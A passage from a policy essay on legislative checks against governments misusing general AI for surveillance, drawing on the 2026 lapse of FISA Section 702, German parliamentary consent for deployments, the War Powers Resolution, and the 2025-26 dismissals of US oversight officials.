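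| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2012 | Renewed it for five years |
| December 31, 2017 | Extended it to January 19 in a stopgap spending bill |
| January 19, 2018 | Renewed it for almost six years |
| December 31, 2023 | Extended it to April 19 in the annual defence bill |
| April 19, 2024 | Renewed it for two years, just after the deadline |
| April 20, 2026 | Extended it by 10 days |
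| April 30, 2026 | Extended it to June 12 |
| June 12, 2026 | Failed to extend it |

Congress therefore kept the power in force at seven of the eight dates. The renewals both limited and expanded it, since a deadline gives reformers and the security services alike a chance to bargain. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) count more than 50 reforms in the 2024 renewal, which they credit with strengthening civil liberties. But the same act let the government compel help from what Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center, called "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

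In April 2026 the House rejected five-year and 18-month extensions of Section 702 after some Republicans broke with their leaders over privacy. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that on April 29 the House passed a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against. The bill also included an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, refused to support it with the ban attached.

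Both chambers then settled for the extension to June 12. In return, senators secured a deal for the government to declassify a secret court opinion on the programme within 15 days, so that Congress could read it before the next vote. The government had apparently not published the opinion when the law expired.

### The fight over Bill Pulte

By early June, negotiators seemed to be nearing a three-year renewal with moderate reforms, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Then President Trump picked Bill Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had little intelligence experience and had used his housing post to scrutinise the president's political opponents.

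Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was in line for the job, because they feared he would use its information as a weapon. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, as CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported. On June 11 the House failed to pass a three-week extension. Trump nominated a federal prosecutor, Jay Clayton, as permanent director the same day, but said that Pulte would still serve "for a short while". Section 702 expired at the end of June 12.

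The sunset let the opposition withhold a surveillance power that it believed a particular official might misuse, without having to prove anything in court. For political opponents, this is the most encouraging part, since under a permanent law they could only have complained. But renewal had been making progress until the Pulte appointment, so a nominee with a less partisan record would probably have received the same power with little trouble.

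The Senate confirmed Clayton as Pulte's replacement in late July, by 51 votes to 47, but that did not bring the law back either. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no apparent hurry to act. The lapse had not stopped the agencies from collecting communications, so lawmakers had less reason to hurry.

### Why collection continues until March 2027

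Under Section 702, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves certifications rather than individual targets. Each certification sets the rules for a whole programme of collection for up to a year. The court approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026, about a month before the April deadline.

Congress had also written a transition provision for the law's expiry. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any "order, authorization, or directive" already in force continues until its own expiry date. Collection can therefore continue for 278 days after the law ended, until March 17, 2027. The court still supervises collection, and companies that hand over messages remain protected from lawsuits.

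Some officials had warned that companies might stop cooperating. Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) calls this a red herring, because a company that refuses faces fines of at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo tried refusing in 2008, after the law that preceded Section 702 expired. A court held that the government's instructions to Yahoo were still valid and ordered the company to comply. Congress later strengthened the transition provision.

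The government can no longer get new certifications, and it was unclear in June whether agencies could add new foreign targets under the existing ones. Once the existing certifications expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. Applying for all of them over a year would take about 958 applications a day, so in practice the agencies would have to drop most of them or find another legal basis.

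On June 6 two Republican Senate committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap left by Section 702's expiry. If a president could do that lawfully, the expiry would have removed Congress's control over the surveillance while leaving the executive able to conduct it.

The expiry also removed a requirement that agencies get a court order before targeting Americans abroad. That safeguard was in Title VII, the part of the statute that contains Section 702, and all of Title VII expired on June 12. A sunset clause can easily end the limits on a power along with the power itself if both are in the same part of a law.

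Because of the timing of the certification, the agencies will have collected for nearly three years under the two-year renewal of Section 702 that Congress passed in April 2024. A certification lasts one year, so renewing it just before the statute expires allows almost another year of collection. The law firm Wiley notes in *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* that the government has in the past sought to renew its directives before the statute expired.

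### The defence bill

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, and the new Congress takes office in January. Supporters of Section 702 want to restore it before then, in the lame-duck session. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes.

Jim Himes, a Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, is one of the strongest advocates of a quick vote on Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes him as saying that if Congress waits, "it's going to be a very different 702". He was arguing for a vote before his own party's new members could take part. An opposition party evidently does not decide as a bloc whether to renew surveillance powers, and its intelligence specialists may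 be closer to the agencies than to their own colleagues.

The government bases its case on the value of the intelligence, saying that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. That figure shows that analysts use the programme heavily, but it doesn't measure how often they could have learned the same thing another way. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director warned Congress that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad.

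The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans. The FBI has improperly searched them for protesters and campaign donors. CSIS's *Section 702*, from a Washington think tank, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax agency. The surveillance court has agreed four times. But in February 2025 a federal district court became the first to rule that some of these searches do require a warrant. An appeal was pending when the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* described the case.

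More than 25 civil society groups object both to the searches and to renewing Section 702 through the defence bill. They told Congress on November 12 that adding the renewal during final negotiations, without adequate debate and a vote, would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). This seems right whatever one thinks of warrants. A lawmaker who opposes the renewal would have to vote against the whole defence budget, so the power's supporters would regain the advantage that a sunset clause gives to opponents.

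Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026) reported on December 7 that dozens of House members from both parties were asking for a separate vote. The House text of the defence bill, dated December 8, is divided into nine parts in the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). No division is named for Section 702, but one deals with intelligence and another with "other matters", so the headings alone don't rule out a renewal. The law was still expired at that point, and the agencies had a little over three months of collection left.

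### Section 215 and the wider record

Another major surveillance power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, had already lapsed on March 15, 2020. It let the FBI get court orders for business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a national security investigation. The NSA had also used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk until Congress stopped that in 2015. The day after Section 215 expired, the Senate passed a short extension, but the House did not take it up. In May the Senate voted 80–16 for a longer renewal with added privacy protections. Trump then came out against the bill, House leaders cancelled their vote, and Congress never revived the power.

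Here too, a transition provision softened the lapse by letting the FBI keep using Section 215 in investigations that had begun before the expiry date, and for offences committed before it. This provision is looser than the one for Section 702, because an investigation into a long-lived group such as al-Qaeda may have no end date. The FBI could also still use ordinary subpoenas and an older, narrower power to obtain some business records, so losing Section 215 limited it less than losing Section 702 would limit the NSA.

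Before both lapses, lawmakers who would normally have voted for the power stopped trusting whoever held it. In 2020 Trump believed that the FBI had used surveillance law against his campaign, and he urged Republicans to vote no. In 2026 Democrats feared that Trump's appointee would use it against them. Such distrust is a good reason to let a power expire, but it arises only when the suspicion is public and enough lawmakers share it.

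The Patriot Act offers a fairer sample of how often sunsets end powers than two prominent lapses do, because Congress put the same expiry date on 16 of its provisions in 2001. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The other two, Section 215 and a power to issue roving wiretaps, lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the Act passed.

American states have used sunsets on a larger scale, for public agencies rather than surveillance powers. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states followed within a few years. Roughly a third of them later repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of staff time and usually ended in renewal, sometimes with changes. Nobody knows which powers or agencies would have survived without a sunset, but the evidence suggests that a sunset mainly provides a recurring chance to amend a power and only occasionally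 ends it.

### What a clause for general AI would have to end

When a surveillance law expires, the agency eventually loses its legal power to make companies hand over messages. An agency with its own general AI does not depend on a supplier in this way, because the model stays on its drives and works as well as before even after the law that authorised it expires. A sunset clause that ended only one part of the arrangement would leave the agency ways around it.

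| If the clause ended only this | The government could still do this |
|---|---|
| Funding | Run the system on money from another programme |
| Computing access | Keep the model and run smaller jobs on a contractor's chips |
| Permission to use it | Hold a working copy and restart it with one instruction |
| Stored data | Make the same files again by rerunning the model |
| The model | Use the profiles it had already written, or smaller models trained on its answers |

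Cutting off funding is the method legislatures know best, but it has failed on a similar programme. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Journalists later found that several of its components had moved to the NSA under new names. An effective clause would therefore have to cover all five items and bind contractors as well as agencies.

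The sunset should apply only to the government's exemption, and the limit on general AI should be permanent. If both expired together, a deadlocked legislature would free everyone to build general AI. The oversight rules also need to outlast the exemption, because someone has to inspect the shutdown of the government's systems. Congress did the opposite when it put a sunset on a check on officials, the post-Watergate law under which independent counsels investigated senior members of government. It let that law expire in 1999.

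Deleting the model is the hardest part, because a government that has spent billions on it will call that a waste, and lawmakers who would pause it may not want to destroy it. They could instead have the model encrypted and the key split among people from different parties and institutions. A lapse would then be easy to reverse, which would make lawmakers more willing to allow one, but it would protect political opponents less well if the agency had kept another copy.

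### A draft clause and three tests

A legislature might write something like this:

> The exemption for general AI and every approval under it end on June 30, 2029. After that day, no public body or contractor may fund, run or hold a general AI system, or use what one has recorded about any person. Inspectors must lock all copies within 30 days and delete them after one year unless the legislature has renewed the exemption. A renewal lasts at most two years and requires a bill on no other subject.

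Under a transition provision like the one for Section 702, an agency could get a one-year approval on June 29, 2029 and carry on until the following June. The draft prevents this by ending every approval on the same day. That rule may be too strict to survive, because if the system also defended the power grid against hackers, that defence would stop overnight, and few lawmakers would vote for that. The long transition weakened the sunset on Section 702 but probably also made the lapse politically possible, because members could vote no without stopping any collection that week. A better draft would let a short list of defensive tasks continue for 60 days, but no searches for people.

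The draft would do worse if a crisis coincided with the expiry date. Supporters of Section 702 pointed out that it was about to lapse during the football World Cup and just before the country's 250th birthday (Reilly and Tiron, 2026, *World Cup, America 250 face new risk with spy law lapse*). Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, thought the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid. Lawmakers resisted this pressure when collection was continuing anyway. They might have given in after a real attack, since Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of September 11.

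The sunset clause could allow a single 30-day extension in an emergency, but only if the leader of the largest opposition party agreed, because a government could fake the emergency. In Forethought's coup scenario, the leader fakes an attack. Setting the expiry date a few months after a general election would also help, because newly elected lawmakers would decide on renewal and an outgoing majority would have less reason to rush.

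The last sentence of the draft requires a separate bill for renewal, but this offers little protection against a must-pass bill. In most systems a legislature can't bind its successors by ordinary law, so a later defence bill that renewed the exemption would override the requirement. Congress passed two of the seven extensions of Section 702 in a spending bill or the defence bill. A chamber could instead adopt a rule that lets any member demand a separate vote on the renewal. The majority could usually waive that rule too, but it would have to do so openly, and each member's vote on the waiver could go on record.

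## Legislative consent before deployment

Under a legislative consent rule, a government must get the legislature's approval before using general AI. If the legislature refuses or never votes, the government may not use it. Under a sunset clause, by contrast, a government can use general AI for years before lawmakers have to vote on it again.

Governments often offer something weaker than consent and call it oversight. With notification, the executive tells the legislature what it is doing but doesn't need an answer. In a closed briefing, officials tell a few members in secret, and those members are not allowed to tell the rest. A later review can establish that a use was wrong, but only after the harm is done. That delay matters a lot to political opponents, because an inquiry that reports a year after an election is too late to change the result.

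### What counts as deployment

Soldiers are fairly easy to count and hard to move unnoticed. Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act (Bundestag 2005) governs military missions abroad. It applies when soldiers take part in an armed operation or will probably become involved in one, and it excludes preparation and planning.

An agency can change how it uses a general AI system from day to day, without buying equipment or moving staff. If "deployment" meant only first switching the system on, the legislature would vote only once. An agency permitted to translate intercepted messages could then search political donors' bank records the same day without another vote.

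| Consent to | How often the legislature would vote | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A system | Once | Covers every later use, including ones nobody had thought of |
| A class of uses | A few times a year | Officials can describe a political task as something else |
| A single operation | Up to thousands of times a day | No legislature could keep up, and politicians would be judging individual cases |

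The Bundestag voted on military missions more than 140 times in roughly the first quarter-century after the Cold War, or five or six times a year. A legislature could vote on classes of AI use at that pace, but it couldn't vote on each task if an agency ran 10,000 a day. Operations against named people should go to a judge, as they would under multi-party control.

Consent to a class offers little protection unless a change of use requires a new vote. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would let the defense secretary exempt autonomous weapons from its limits. The secretary would have to notify Congress again if a modification substantially changed an exempted system's algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets. A consent rule could use the same list but require a vote instead of a notice. To protect political opponents, it should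 also require a vote when the government gives another agency access or connects a new store of data about residents.

The German exclusion for preparation would also need to be narrowed. Planning a military mission harms nobody, but an agency that tests an AI on real tax returns reads them before the legislature has consented.

### Germany's parliamentary army

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court established the requirement for legislative consent there. According to the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, the court held in June 1993, after the opposition Social Democrats went to court, that sending soldiers to Somalia required the approval of the Bundestag, the German parliament, which approved the mission in early July. On July 12, 1994, the court ruled that parliament must consent to every armed mission abroad, in principle in advance, as the Bundestag's *The influence of the Defence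 Committee on international missions of the Bundeswehr* explains.

The 2005 Act requires the government's request to state the mission's task, area, legal basis, maximum number of troops, duration and cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it, and it can revoke its consent later.

German governments can't avoid a Bundestag vote simply by saying that a mission isn't a deployment. In early 2003, as the Iraq war approached, German crews flew over Turkey in NATO's AWACS surveillance aircraft. The government called the flights routine and didn't ask for a vote. The Free Democrats, then in opposition, sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2008) held that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights. But the flights had lasted about seven weeks and had ended five years earlier. A ruling that late would do very little for an opposition party if the government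 had used AI to spy on it before an election.

The Bundestag has apparently never refused a government's request to deploy troops, so the German rule has done almost nothing if judged by refusals alone. A chancellor normally has a majority there and can put pressure on it. In November 2001, Gerhard Schröder combined a vote of confidence with the vote on sending troops to the American-led campaign after the September 11 attacks, so coalition members who opposed the mission could block it only by bringing down their own government. He won by 336 votes to 326.

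Refusing consent can also do too much harm to be a realistic option. *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad*, a paper from the Bundestag's research service, concludes that missions in defence of a NATO ally need approval like any other, but that parliament appears to have little political room to refuse. A legislature would have similar trouble refusing an AI system after an agency had bought it, trained staff on it and connected it to the power grid's defences, so the first vote should come before the purchase.

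The rule probably restrains governments more than the number of refusals suggests, because a government that needs consent will avoid proposing missions that parliament would reject, and has to put limits on the mission in writing. But nobody can count the missions that German governments never proposed. Parliaments in other countries have refused governments that had a majority. In March 2003 the Turkish parliament rejected a plan to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey, although the governing party held about two-thirds of the seats. The motion got 264 votes to 250, but 19 abstentions left it three short of the majority it needed. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted 285–272 against air strikes on Syria. The prime minister, David Cameron, complied, although no statute required him to.

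### The War Powers Resolution

The US Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), it works in four steps:

1. The president consults Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities.
2. Without a declaration of war, the president notifies Congress within 48 hours of sending them.
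3. The president ends the operation after 60 days unless Congress has authorised it, with up to 30 more days to withdraw safely.
4. Congress can order an earlier withdrawal by a concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers and does not go to the president.

The 60-day limit comes closest to requiring consent, but it applies only after the fighting has started. A similar limit for AI would allow 60 days of use without consent, long enough to cover an entire British general election campaign.

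Presidents have mostly avoided the limit by not acknowledging that the 60 days had begun. Of the 136 reports they sent Congress under the law from 1975 to September 2012, only one cited the provision that starts the count. That report covered the 1975 rescue of the crew of the merchant ship *Mayaguez*, an operation that was already over. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the 60 days by arguing that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities", a word the law doesn't define. Every president since 1973 has considered the law's central features unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*.

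Congress has also had trouble using the fourth step. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling suggested that a resolution has no legal force unless it goes to the president for signature or veto. Congress can pass a joint resolution, which does go to the president, but Donald Trump vetoed one in 2019 that would have ended US support for the Saudi war in Yemen (DeCamp, 2026, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*).

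The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 has been the hardest test. In June both chambers directed Trump to withdraw US forces, the Senate by 50 votes to 48. It was the first time both had passed such a resolution under the 1973 law, according to Zengerle's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (2026). The White House replied that the vote had "no significance" and that there were no hostilities to withdraw from, because a ceasefire in April had ended them (ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026)).

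In July Trump declared the ceasefire over, and American air strikes continued. The House passed a second resolution 214–208, but the Senate rejected a similar one 47–49 (Associated Press, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026). The Senate rejected another in September, 49–50 (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*, 2026).

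Democrats won the November midterms but still have no direct way to end the war. Anderson (2026) notes in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will still lack the votes to overcome a filibuster on their own or override a veto. The president can continue the war if Congress deadlocks, whereas German troops stay home unless the Bundestag can agree to send them. A German court will also decide whether a mission needed approval. American courts have declined to resolve most such disputes, and Anderson told Zengerle it was unclear who would have standing to sue over the June resolution.

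The US War Powers Resolution is useful because it gets presidents to report most military operations, but it rarely makes them stop one. A consent rule for AI therefore needs to bar deployment unless the legislature consents, and to let opposition parties challenge violations in court.

### Briefings for eight people

For the most sensitive covert operations, US law lets the president report to only eight members of Congress, or 1.5% of the total. They are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each of the two intelligence committees.

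The Bush administration told only a small group of this kind about Stellarwind, the secret programme that preceded Section 702. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he couldn't let a typist see the letter. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and without staff or lawyers to consult, he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. It reminded him of Total Information Awareness. The public learned of the programme from the *New York Times* more than two years later.

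During those years the administration could truthfully say it had briefed the opposition, but the opposition couldn't get expert advice, warn colleagues or call a vote. A briefing on general AI would probably be worse, since a senator would need a technical expert even to know which questions to ask.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, but a legislature can publicly debate a type of use without revealing a specific operation. Foreign spies learn little from a vote on whether an agency may use AI to search residents' records by name. Members who see the secret details should be able to bring their own lawyers and engineers with security clearances, and to take the matter to a full committee in closed session.

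### Congress, courts or contracts

Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, argues that Congress should settle the limits on AI surveillance. Huddleston, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with Judge Rita Lin that these questions were not for the court to answer in Anthropic's lawsuit. Huddleston proposes that Congress:

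- set limits on what agencies may do with government data
- stop agencies from buying bulk data to get around the law
- reform programmes such as Section 702
- require approvals such as warrants and subpoenas for the use of surveillance technology.

The first is modeled on the law on census and statistical data, which keeps agencies from reusing information for unrelated purposes. Huddleston wants rules that apply to any technology and restrain the government's use of AI without restricting AI development.

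There are strong reasons not to rely on contracts, since they bind only their parties and Anthropic couldn't check whether the Pentagon kept to its terms. Huddleston's case against the courts is about who writes the rules, since warrants still need judges. The position also has support beyond libertarians. John Peluso, a conservative policy analyst, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* that Congress should reconsider which personal data companies may sell, because AI can analyse purchases on a scale that was impossible before.

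Huddleston asks for general laws, which differ from a requirement for legislative consent. A general law permits any use its drafters didn't forbid, and they will miss many uses of a technology this new. A consent rule forbids those uses until the legislature approves them.

Two bills in the Senate in 2026 would limit military AI surveillance. The AI Guardrails Act, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, would stop the Defense Department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". This limit would apply to data from any source, including purchased location records. The defense secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons, with notice to Congress, but not its limits on surveillance. The bill would bind the NSA, which is part of the department, but not the FBI, the immigration agencies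 or the tax authorities.

It would also ban using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, but officials could avoid this ban by naming a second purpose. A requirement for an individual legal basis would not prevent selective enforcement either, since each of the fifty critics fined for bad accounts had broken the rules.

The other bill, from the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would have the defense secretary list "high-consequence" uses of AI, including domestic surveillance. Each use would need written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) from Gillibrand's office. One under secretary, Emil Michael, handled the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Congress would be notified, but the executive branch would be approving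 its own requests.

According to Newswav, the Pentagon says it has no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which it calls illegal. If that is true, a ban would hardly constrain it. But the department and its critics may define surveillance differently, particularly when the data come from a broker.

In June, NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that Slotkin expected the Senate's annual defence bill to include her text. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust guardrails in the final law (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).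 Neither senator's bill requires a vote of Congress before the military uses AI on residents.

### When the incumbent's party has the majority

A consent rule is weakest when the incumbent's own party controls the legislature. In July most Republicans in both chambers voted to back Trump's war, although many had privately questioned how he was handling it. Trump had already called the four House Republicans who voted against him in June "GRANDSTANDERS!" Consent from a loyal majority may even help an incumbent, who can then say that the people's representatives approved the surveillance.

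If the incumbent's party holds 55 of 100 seats, it can approve deployment alone under a simple-majority rule. It would need five votes from other parties under a three-fifths rule and 12 under a two-thirds rule. Legislatures could also give the opposition a veto, guarantee it information or ban funding.

| Rule | What it would do | Deadlock it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majority | Require votes from outside the governing party, unless it has won two-thirds of the seats | 34 of 100 members could block a useful system to win an unrelated concession |
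| Opposition veto | Let the largest opposition party refuse, whatever its size | One party could refuse everything before an election |
| Minority right to information | Let a fixed share of members demand documents and witnesses | None, because the government can carry on |
| Funding ban | Cut off money for a forbidden use | A budget fight could stop unrelated work |

A party can win a supermajority of seats without a supermajority of votes. In Hungary in 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, so it could have met a two-thirds requirement without any opposition votes. An opposition veto avoids this problem, though an incumbent could help a friendly party become the largest opposition group.

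A right to information can't stop anything by itself, so it works better when members can act on what they learn. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force a committee of inquiry, and an opposition group can take the government to the Constitutional Court. A right to information is probably the easiest of the four rules to defend, because it protects opponents without giving them power over policy. Its main drawback is a greater risk of leaks.

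Funding bans are harder to enforce on software than on aircraft carriers. Using AI to read everything that 10,000 activists write might cost $100 a day, which an agency could hide in almost any budget. Officials have also evaded bans on much larger sums. After Congress cut off military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s, members of the Reagan administration funded them with the proceeds of secret arms sales to Iran. A legislature that the incumbent controls also won't pass a ban.

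It makes sense to vary the voting rule with the use. A simple majority could approve cyber-defence and foreign intelligence, where a long deadlock might be dangerous. Any class of use that involves searching residents' political activity, or singling out parties, journalists or campaign groups, could also require the opposition's agreement. If the legislature deadlocked on these uses, investigators would mostly keep working as they do now, with warrants and narrower tools. Some criminals would escape for longer, which is a real drawback but seems worth accepting.

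### Acting first in an emergency

The usual objection to requiring consent first is that emergencies leave no time for a vote. German law lets the government deploy troops before a vote when danger is imminent. The government must then ask the Bundestag for approval without delay, and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses.

In 2015 Germany's Constitutional Court considered an armed evacuation from Libya that had finished before parliament could vote. It held that the government had to inform parliament about a completed mission but didn't need its approval. *German court clears the way for military deployments without parliamentary approval* (Bach, 2015), published on a socialist website, condemned the ruling as a gift to the executive. The ruling seems reasonable for an evacuation that was already over, because a vote could no longer have stopped it.

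Requiring legislative approval only for unfinished tasks would be a bad rule for AI, because a search of an opposition party's messages might finish in minutes, and officials would almost always be done before anyone could vote. The government should have to seek approval even for a finished task. If the legislature refused, inspectors should delete the results and courts should reject any evidence based on them. Officials would still remember what they had read, so any emergency power to use AI before a vote should not cover political searches at all.

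The permission must also end if the legislature doesn't vote. The War Powers Resolution suspends its 60-day limit if an armed attack leaves Congress physically unable to meet. That exception is sensible if the attack is real, but a similar one would benefit a leader who faked an attack, as in Forethought's coup scenario, and kept lawmakers from meeting. An emergency permission for AI could instead expire after seven days without a vote, whatever the reason.

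That would be dangerous if a real attack had scattered the legislature and the AI was helping to keep the electricity on. Germany's constitution provides for a joint committee of 48 members that can act for parliament in wartime if parliament can't meet. Two-thirds of its members come from the Bundestag, in proportion to party strength. A country could choose a similar committee in advance to vote on emergency uses of AI, with seats for the opposition that the government can't fill.

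## Whether safeguards survive a government that wants them gone

A parliament can reserve seats for the opposition on an emergency committee, but a government that wants to act alone may abolish the committee, ignore it, or describe its actions as outside the committee's remit. It may be able to get around two-person rules, keyholder boards, sunset clauses and consent votes in similar ways.

If the executive runs a safeguard, it works only while the executive wants it to. That is enough to stop a rogue analyst, because the analyst's superiors also want the analyst stopped. But an incumbent who means to use general AI against the opposition has a reason to remove the safeguard, so it fails against the misuse it was meant to prevent. How easily it fails depends on who can remove it, how fast, and who would notice. The answers below are rough judgements and would vary between countries.

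| Safeguard | Who could remove it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule inside an agency | The head of the agency | The same day | The staff who used to approve requests |
| Board of keyholders | Whoever can dismiss the members, or the legislature | Days, or the time it takes to pass a law | Almost everyone, because the members can speak |
| Split encryption key | Anyone with another copy of the model | Minutes | Possibly nobody |
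| Sunset clause | A majority of the legislature | One vote | Anyone who reads the bill |
| Legislative consent | A majority, or officials who give the use another name | One vote, or no time at all | Possibly nobody, if officials rename the use |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Whoever can retrain the model or buy a different one | Days or weeks | People who test the model |

Whether people notice that a government has disabled a safeguard probably matters more than how quickly it does so. An incumbent who sacks an oversight board in a day alerts the opposition, the press and the courts, but could bypass the board without alerting anyone by running a second copy of the model. It would help to design safeguards so that people can tell when they fail. For example, a board could be required to publish a short statement every month, so that people would notice if one was missing.

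### The dismissals of 2025

Donald Trump dismissed two kinds of overseer in the first week of his second term, and the lawsuits that followed are a good test of how well US law protects overseers.

Inspectors general work inside government departments to find fraud, waste and misconduct. On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed 17 of them, by the count in Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). They received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their departments then cut their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

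In his first term, Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving reasons beyond a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law & Crime. When Trump dismissed inspectors again in 2025, he gave neither. Eight of them sued, and that September Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law. She still refused to reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. By then he had nominated replacements for several of them. In July 2026 Reyes set a timetable for the next round of motions, on what other remedies the inspectors could receive.

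The second body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, would be an obvious choice to examine a government's use of general AI for surveillance. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2025) notes that it has reported on Section 702 and on the mass surveillance of phone records under Section 215. On January 21, 2025, the White House told two of its Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days. They refused, and Trump dismissed them and a third Democrat. That left the board with one member, too few for the quorum it needs to take official decisions.

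The administration argued that the Constitution lets the president remove people who exercise his executive authority (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The Justice Department added that the board's statute contains no clear protection against dismissal (MLex, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025).

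In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten, inferring the protection from the board's design as an independent body. The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended his order 41 days later, on July 1. It thought the government was likely to win, because a president can generally dismiss officers of this rank unless Congress clearly says otherwise. It later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The appeal still appeared to be undecided in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to protect the board's independence. By then Felten could not have returned even if he won, because Walton's order allowed him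 to serve until January 29, 2026 at the latest.

The Supreme Court decided the similar case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision "reshapes our government" (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The next day the court refused to hear the case of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who lose their jobs (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). There is at least one limit, since the court also held that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case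 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

Less than two weeks later, Trump had removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission (Blacksberg, 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). The midterm elections were four months away. Career staff could continue the daily work, but DiMolfetta (2026) warned in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* that the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology and standards.

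These cases suggest that a board with members from both parties offers little protection in the United States if it sits inside the executive branch. They also suggest a partial remedy, which is to require a board's approval by law before anyone can use general AI. When a board can only object, dismissing its members frees the government to act. If its approval were required, dismissing them would leave the system locked until somebody replaced them. This works only if the incumbent can't choose the replacements. Congress could appoint some of its own members to the board, but the Supreme Court has restricted Congress's power to control the executive other than by passing laws. Judges are the safer choice, since a president can't dismiss them.

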